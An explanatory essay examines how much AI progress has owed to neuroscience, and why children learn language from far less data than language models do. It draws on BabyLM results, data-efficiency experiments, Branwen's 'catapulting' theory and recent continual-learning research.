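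Convolutional networks drew on a more specific finding about the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one exact place, and others that respond to it anywhere within a small area. Fukushima alternated layers of these two types in his 1980 network, and Yann LeCun later trained similar networks to read handwritten postcodes. This line of work led to the breakthrough in machine vision in 2012, which persuaded many researchers and investors to take neural networks seriously. Today's language models mostly do without convolution, and many process a picture by cutting it into square patches and treating the patches much like words.

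Reinforcement learning draws more on animal behaviour than on neuroscience. Sutton and Barto developed their temporal-difference rule from psychologists' theories of how an animal learns that a signal means food, and the link to dopamine came later. DeepSeek's method compares each answer's score with the average for its group instead of using that rule. It still relies on the much older idea of repeating whatever brings a reward, which animal trainers knew long before anyone recorded from a neuron.

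The two methods that matter most for language models came from outside neuroscience. One is backpropagation, which is based on a general technique that Seppo Linnainmaa described in 1970 as a way of tracking how rounding errors build up in a computer program. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist who used the method because he wanted to understand the mind, but it didn't come from studying the mind. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that the brain probably doesn't learn this way, because the error signals would have to travel backwards along connections that carry signals in only one direction.

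Researchers at Google developed the transformer for machine translation. Earlier networks processed the words of a sentence one at a time, which left much of the hardware idle, so the researchers wanted a network that could process them all at once. They built it around "attention", a term borrowed from psychology. Here it means a weighted average in which each token takes more from the tokens that match it best. The design fits graphics processors very well, which is a large part of why it scaled.

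Taken literally, the phrase "without neuroscience" is false, because the basic unit of every language model began as a simplified model of a nerve cell. But the ideas that AI clearly took from neuroscience all date from before 1990, and most concern the general kind of machine to build. The transformer, larger training runs, written reasoning and rewards for checked answers turned a weak text predictor into a system that can solve difficult math problems, and none of these steps required a discovery about the brain.

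### Scale with engineering

Nobody has scaled up the GPT-3 recipe thousands of times without changing anything else, so the record can't show whether scale alone would have been enough, and nostalgebraist's doubts about scale remain partly untested. There is better evidence for the value of large-scale training on text, which gave models most of their knowledge and made the later training possible. But DeepSeek's experiment shows that much of a text predictor's ability can go unused.

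The record so far suggests that AI has advanced through both scale and continued engineering. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much each had contributed to progress in text prediction since 2012. By their estimate, better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after four years the same result took about one sixty-fourth as much. Growth in computation had still contributed more. Their figures stop in 2023, before the large gains from reinforcement learning, which also needed a new method first and then a great deal of computation.

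People still supply most of the new ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, OpenAI researchers who worked on post-training and safety for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

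AI is nevertheless speeding up the search. METR studied Anthropic for more than two months and concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

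Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster-growing spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. But if METR is even roughly right, trial and error is getting quicker, which makes researchers more likely to find whatever is still missing without needing a theory of the brain. Progress may be slower on research judgement, where no program can mark the answers, so reinforcement learning gets less feedback.

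## Why people learn from less data and keep learning

By the age of five, children handle grammar much as adults do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children have heard about 50 million words by then. Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words, or 540,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

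The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Qwen3 also learned computer code, a good deal of law and chemistry, and more than a hundred languages and dialects. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller estimate. Children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire a language, and language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. To find out how much of this gap comes from a difference in how they learn, researchers have to train a model on roughly the input a child gets.

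### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, teams in the annual BabyLM Challenge have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the latest round, says the aim is to connect language model training with the study of human cognition.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences like the ones about keys and cabinets. These are some of the scores that Bazin and colleagues collected:

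| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One person | – | about 90% |
| Majority vote of 20 people | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT did better on 10 million words than GPT-2 did on 100 million. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, using the words on either side. That is a small step towards Marblestone's idea of a learner that predicts any part of its input from any other part. (GPT-BERT also had a different design and different training text, so the extra objective doesn't deserve all the credit.)

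The models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's "is", which comes second. Someone who moved the first one would say, "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance on questions, and more text didn't help. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, on a wider set of constructions that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar.

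This weakens the argument by Hinton and others that language models show language need not be innate. Models that master these constructions were trained on far more language than any child hears, so Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models' success can't refute the claim that a child's experience is too limited to teach grammar by itself. The failures don't prove that grammar is innate either, since a better-designed model might succeed on the same text.

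*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry trained on 100 million words beat GPT-BERT that year. The best newcomer averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. New training objectives and designs again helped most. For example, the team that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word contest hid the words its model was worst at predicting. But that model scored only 8.4 for human-likeness, against 19.8 for GPT-2, on measures such as reading times and the order in which children learn words.

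The 2026 round added a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe a model that was in first place when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They had a large language model summarise the English training text and translate it into the other two languages, and they trained their own model on single characters instead of longer tokens. The gain is useful to engineers but is weaker evidence about how children learn, because the large language model that rewrote the text had learned from an enormous amount of writing.

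The models also don't benefit consistently from the kind of speech children hear. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text, although another study found that child-oriented text helped. Bazin's team take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. Their suspicion is reasonable, but researchers still disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, learn to talk despite hearing very little of it.

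### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Childhood may be better compared to a model's fine-tuning than to its pretraining. If evolution trained the brain over hundreds of millions of years, a newborn might resemble an already pretrained model.

The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the total is about 750 megabytes. Storing just one bit for each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the genome could hold a network of 375 million weights, a quarter the size of the largest GPT-2, but that would leave no room for instructions for building the rest of the body.

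The genome has even less room for anything specific to language. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters. Recording the position and identity of each would take around 40 megabytes, and most of those differences probably have no effect.

So evolution can pass down structure that follows a rule, but not a vocabulary or anything else that would need a separate genetic instruction for each connection. An instruction to connect every cell of one type to the nearest cells of another type is short but could set a billion connections. Foals walk within hours of birth, so genes can clearly build circuits that work with hardly any practice.

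The inborn training objectives that Marblestone proposes would also fit easily in the genome. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone* (2025), he compares them to "a lot of Python code". Ten thousand lines of code, at 50 bytes a line, would fill less than a thousandth of the genome.

A good starting bias saves data. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues trained a model on artificial languages made of brackets before training it on English, and it then needed about a third less English to reach the same loss. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this technique as one possible use for spare computation when text runs out. The saving is still far too small to explain the thousandfold gap between people and models. Evolution had much more time and may have produced far better biases, but nobody has yet written one down and shown that it closes the gap.

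### Do the senses supply the missing data?

LeCun thinks the data gap disappears if we count everything a child sees. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10^15 bytes. A large language model at the time was trained on about 10^13 tokens at 2 bytes each, so the child had taken in some 50 times as much data. He has since lowered the rate to about 2 megabytes a second, which brings the child's total close to that of a recent model.

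Branwen replies in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the raw number of bytes means little, because most of what we see is redundant. Somebody who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bytes from a view that barely changes. Estimates of the information in a picture are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child's view changes enough to need 1,000 new tokens every ten seconds, the total over 16,000 hours is about 6 billion tokens, or one six-thousandth of what Qwen3 was trained on. The ten-second interval is a guess that heavily affects the answer, but any estimate that counts only new information depends on a similar guess.

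People born blind provide a better test, since they get none of the visual input that LeCun counted. They still learn to talk, and their vocabulary includes the words for seeing. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl, Kelli, who used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. When told to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, while Kelli raised her hands. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2019 that blind adults judge the meanings of words such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted adults do.

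The evidence from people who are deaf and blind is harder to use. Helen Keller learned English through words spelled into her palm and later earned a university degree, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Many people born deafblind also have other disabilities, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the missing senses.

Deaf children who grow up without a sign language receive all the visual data LeCun counts, yet, as described earlier, they struggle to understand other people's beliefs. Blind children who hear plenty of talk miss far more data, but their understanding usually suffers far less. This is hard to explain if the amount of data is what matters.

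Adding pictures hasn't improved models' language much either. In the 2025 BabyLM round, a baseline that learned from text and captioned pictures averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, while GPT-2 scored 55.4 from text alone. Static pictures are a poor substitute for moving things that a child can pick up and drop, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from richer experience. LeCun may well be right that a machine needs such experience to understand the physical world, but it is a much less convincing explanation of how children learn language from so few words.

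### A better rule, or better lessons?

Children also influence what they learn from, which in theory can greatly reduce the data they need. Suppose a metal melts somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and you want to find its melting point to within a degree or so. If you test temperatures at random, you need about a thousand measurements. If you test the middle of the remaining range each time, you need ten.

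A March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposes a design for AI that can choose how it learns. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes one part that would learn by watching, another that would learn by acting, and a third that would decide when to do each and what to pay attention to. Toddlers switch between watching and trying all the time, but engineers make those decisions for today's models.

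Branwen doubts that children choose very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a new game they seem to press things more or less at random. A child might still notice something new on the fortieth viewing. BabyLM has tested two versions of the idea. Many teams have ordered their text from easy to hard, which hasn't consistently helped, although using the model's own errors to set the order has sometimes worked well. In 2025 teams could also have a larger model correct the small one or score its stories. The best of these entries averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below GPT-2 trained on plain text, and Charpentier and colleagues say that interaction doesn't yet work as well as ordinary pretraining.

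The brain might instead get more out of each example. It probably doesn't learn by backpropagation, so its learning rule could be a better one. But since 1949 researchers have been proposing rules that real neurons could follow, and according to Branwen every one has done worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. He quotes Hinton's suspicion that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

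Networks can learn as well as animals when both learn from the same material. Justin Wood's laboratory raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was on a screen. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained transformers on simulated views from inside such a chamber, and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. Large language models can also learn quickly from their prompts. After Google's Gemini 1.5 was given a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it translated the language about as well as a person who had used the same materials.

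Models seem to acquire this quick learning only after a lot of slow learning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that the attention heads behind it form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the larger BabyLM allowance. So a model that has read only as much as a child lacks the ability that makes larger models look efficient.

### Catapulting

Branwen's explanation is that brains are very large networks that learn differently. He thinks ordinary training stops too soon, once a network has reached the nearest weights that predict its data well. Those weights mostly encode memorised examples and shortcuts. The weights that encode the general rule are much further away, and training in small steps takes a very long time to reach them.

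He wants to throw the network out of the first solution by making the learning rate (the size of each step) very high, then low, then high again. A simple case shows why this could work. Near a solution, suppose the loss is ½cx², where x is a weight's distance from its best value and c is larger the more steeply the loss rises on either side. The slope is cx, so one step with learning rate r changes x to (1 − rc)x. With r = 0.3, a weight that starts 0.1 away moves like this:

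| Step | Wide valley (c = 1) | Narrow valley (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.070 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.034 | −0.8 |

The weight settles in the wide valley but bounces out of the narrow one. Branwen expects memorised answers to lie in narrow valleys, because they depend on precise weights, and general rules to lie in wide ones, because many settings of the weights carry out the same simple rule. The network that learned to add by rotating made a similar switch from memorised answers to a general rule, though the cause was a penalty on large weights rather than a high learning rate.

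His network would have at least 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The extra weights would give it smooth routes from one solution to the next. It would train on about 100 million words and appear to be failing for most of that training. The words would be as varied as possible, so that memorising them would be of little use.

Branwen thinks several oddities make sense if brains learn this way. We forget early childhood because the brain keeps reusing the same connections. Children develop in spurts, with setbacks before each advance. Savants such as Kim Peek, who memorised whole books but couldn't explain common proverbs, would be people whose learning stopped at the memorising stage. Branwen knew all these facts when he devised the theory, so his ingenious explanations of them are weak evidence for it. The link between wide valleys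 and general rules is also shaky. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can turn a wide valley into a narrow one without changing the network's answers.

Branwen proposes two tests. The first is to take the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, train some models in the usual way and others with catapulting, and compare how fast their errors fall as they get more data. If the usual error is D^−0.1, where D is the number of training examples, and the catapulted error is 4 × D^−0.2, the catapulted model will be worse until D reaches about a million and better after that. Researchers could then look inside the catapulted model to check that it had learned a real method of arithmetic. The second test uses image classifiers. If catapulting let even a small classifier resist the tiny, deliberate changes to a picture that fool ordinary networks, Branwen says,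 only his theory and the one it builds on would have predicted it.

Nobody has trained anything close to his full-sized network. The nearest experiment is in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), though they don't present it as a test of his idea. They trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on only 100 million tokens, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles and penalising large weights most when the rate was low. They saved a copy after each cycle, trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before, and combined the copies' predictions. Together, the copies performed as well as a standard model would with about 12.9 times as much text.

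Much of that gain came from combining models. Eight models trained separately, without the cycles, already gave a gain of about 10 times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that repeating a text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes, but the benefit then fades quickly unless engineers use heavy penalties and combine models. An earlier study, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), needed 5.17 times less data than its baseline.

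A thirteenfold reduction in data covers about one of the three or four factors of ten that separate models from children. It was also measured at a low level of performance, since the combined model answered only 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, and guessing gets about 25%. But researchers went from a fivefold to a thirteenfold reduction in less than a year using general methods, and neither study relied on a theory of the brain.

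### Learning after release

People also keep learning. You may remember tomorrow what a colleague told you this morning, but a company usually stops updating a model's weights before releasing it. The model can use what you tell it for the rest of the conversation, and then the information is gone unless another program has saved it.

Companies could keep training the model, but new learning tends to damage old learning. In this tiny example, a network stores two facts in three weights, which all start at zero. Its answer to the first question is the sum of weights 1 and 2, which should be 1. Its answer to the second is the sum of weights 2 and 3, which should be −1.

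| Training | Weights | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then second fact only | 0.5, −0.25, −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Both facts in turn, many times | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training on the second fact alone makes the network forget the first, because both depend on weight 2. Some set of weights fits both facts, but gradient descent finds it only if training continues to include the first fact. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says they first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models.

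The brain seems to avoid it by having two kinds of memory. The hippocampus stores the day's events quickly, in patterns that overlap relatively little. The cortex changes slowly, as the hippocampus replays those events during sleep. The commenter who compared the mind to Microsoft Word concludes that people are less different from language models than they appear. On this view, the brain's long-term learning is also slow and repetitive, and a model's context (the text in front of it) serves as its short-term memory.

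A child who hears 50 million words in five years hears about 27,000 a day, so a language model with a context of a million tokens could hold nearly a month of them. But the model has nothing like sleep to turn what is in its context into lasting memories. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare it to someone with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new memories.

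Even people with severe amnesia can improve with practice in a way that a released language model doesn't. Henry Molaison, the best-known such patient, lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. He still got better at tracing a star in a mirror from one day to the next, although he didn't remember having done it before.

There are other reasons to doubt that context and sleep explain the whole difference. Behrouz's team point out that the brain starts to stabilise a new memory soon after learning, while the person is still awake. Sleep may also have a different main purpose. Giulio Tononi theorises that connections between neurons grow stronger all day and the brain has to sleep to shrink them all together, which would save energy and might discourage memorising. Branwen notes that an artificial network doesn't need to sleep to replay old experience, since engineers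 can mix old examples into each batch of new ones.

Byrnes raises a more basic doubt about whether having a textbook in the context amounts to learning the subject. His proposed linear algebra test, described earlier, would help settle this.

### Continual learning in 2026

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies for forgetting into replaying old data, limiting how much the weights that matter most for old skills can change, and adding capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning instead lets different parts of a network change at different speeds.

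Behrouz's team, several of whom work at Google, added a sleep phase to this design. While awake, the model stores new material in its fast-changing parts. During sleep, it unlocks fresh weights in a slower part and trains them to reproduce what the faster part has learned. It then "dreams" by generating its own practice examples and using reinforcement learning to get better at them. The researchers report that sleep helped the model take in new facts, learn from a few examples and learn a series of tasks.

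Other researchers let a model edit itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November experiment by Jiajun Fan's team, in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures on maths problems. The model found and weakened a pattern of internal activity associated with answers that ran out of space. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. The improvement is lasting and required no further training, but the model corrected an existing fault rather than learning a new subject.

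Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With 2026 nearly over, the methods described here are still research projects. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out a practical obstacle as well. Companies trust a model partly because it behaves the same way from day to day, and a model that learned from each user would not.

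### What more data can make up for

The gap is strong evidence that models and people learn differently. A model that reads as much as a child hears still can't form questions as a child does, and models stop learning once companies release them. A fully trained model could still handle a sentence the way an adult does, because two learners can reach the same method by different routes. But the gap weakens Hammond's argument that efficient learners should end up with similar solutions.

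This gap in data efficiency is much weaker evidence against the capability claim, because engineers can supply more data. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 600,000 years to get through Qwen3's training text, but a data centre can process it in months. Models that learned this inefficiently still solved famous problems in November 2026.

Training on more data can help only if the data exists. Mandal and colleagues write that leading models have already used a substantial fraction of the available high-quality text. Little was ever written about how to load one family's dishwasher or which of a company's rules its staff ignore, yet a new employee learns such things in a few weeks. Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" because he thinks it keeps today's models from becoming truly general intelligence. If sleep phases like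 the one Behrouz's team built solve this problem, neuroscience will deserve some credit for the idea, although AI researchers were already using the methods that implement it, such as reinforcement learning and training one network to imitate another.
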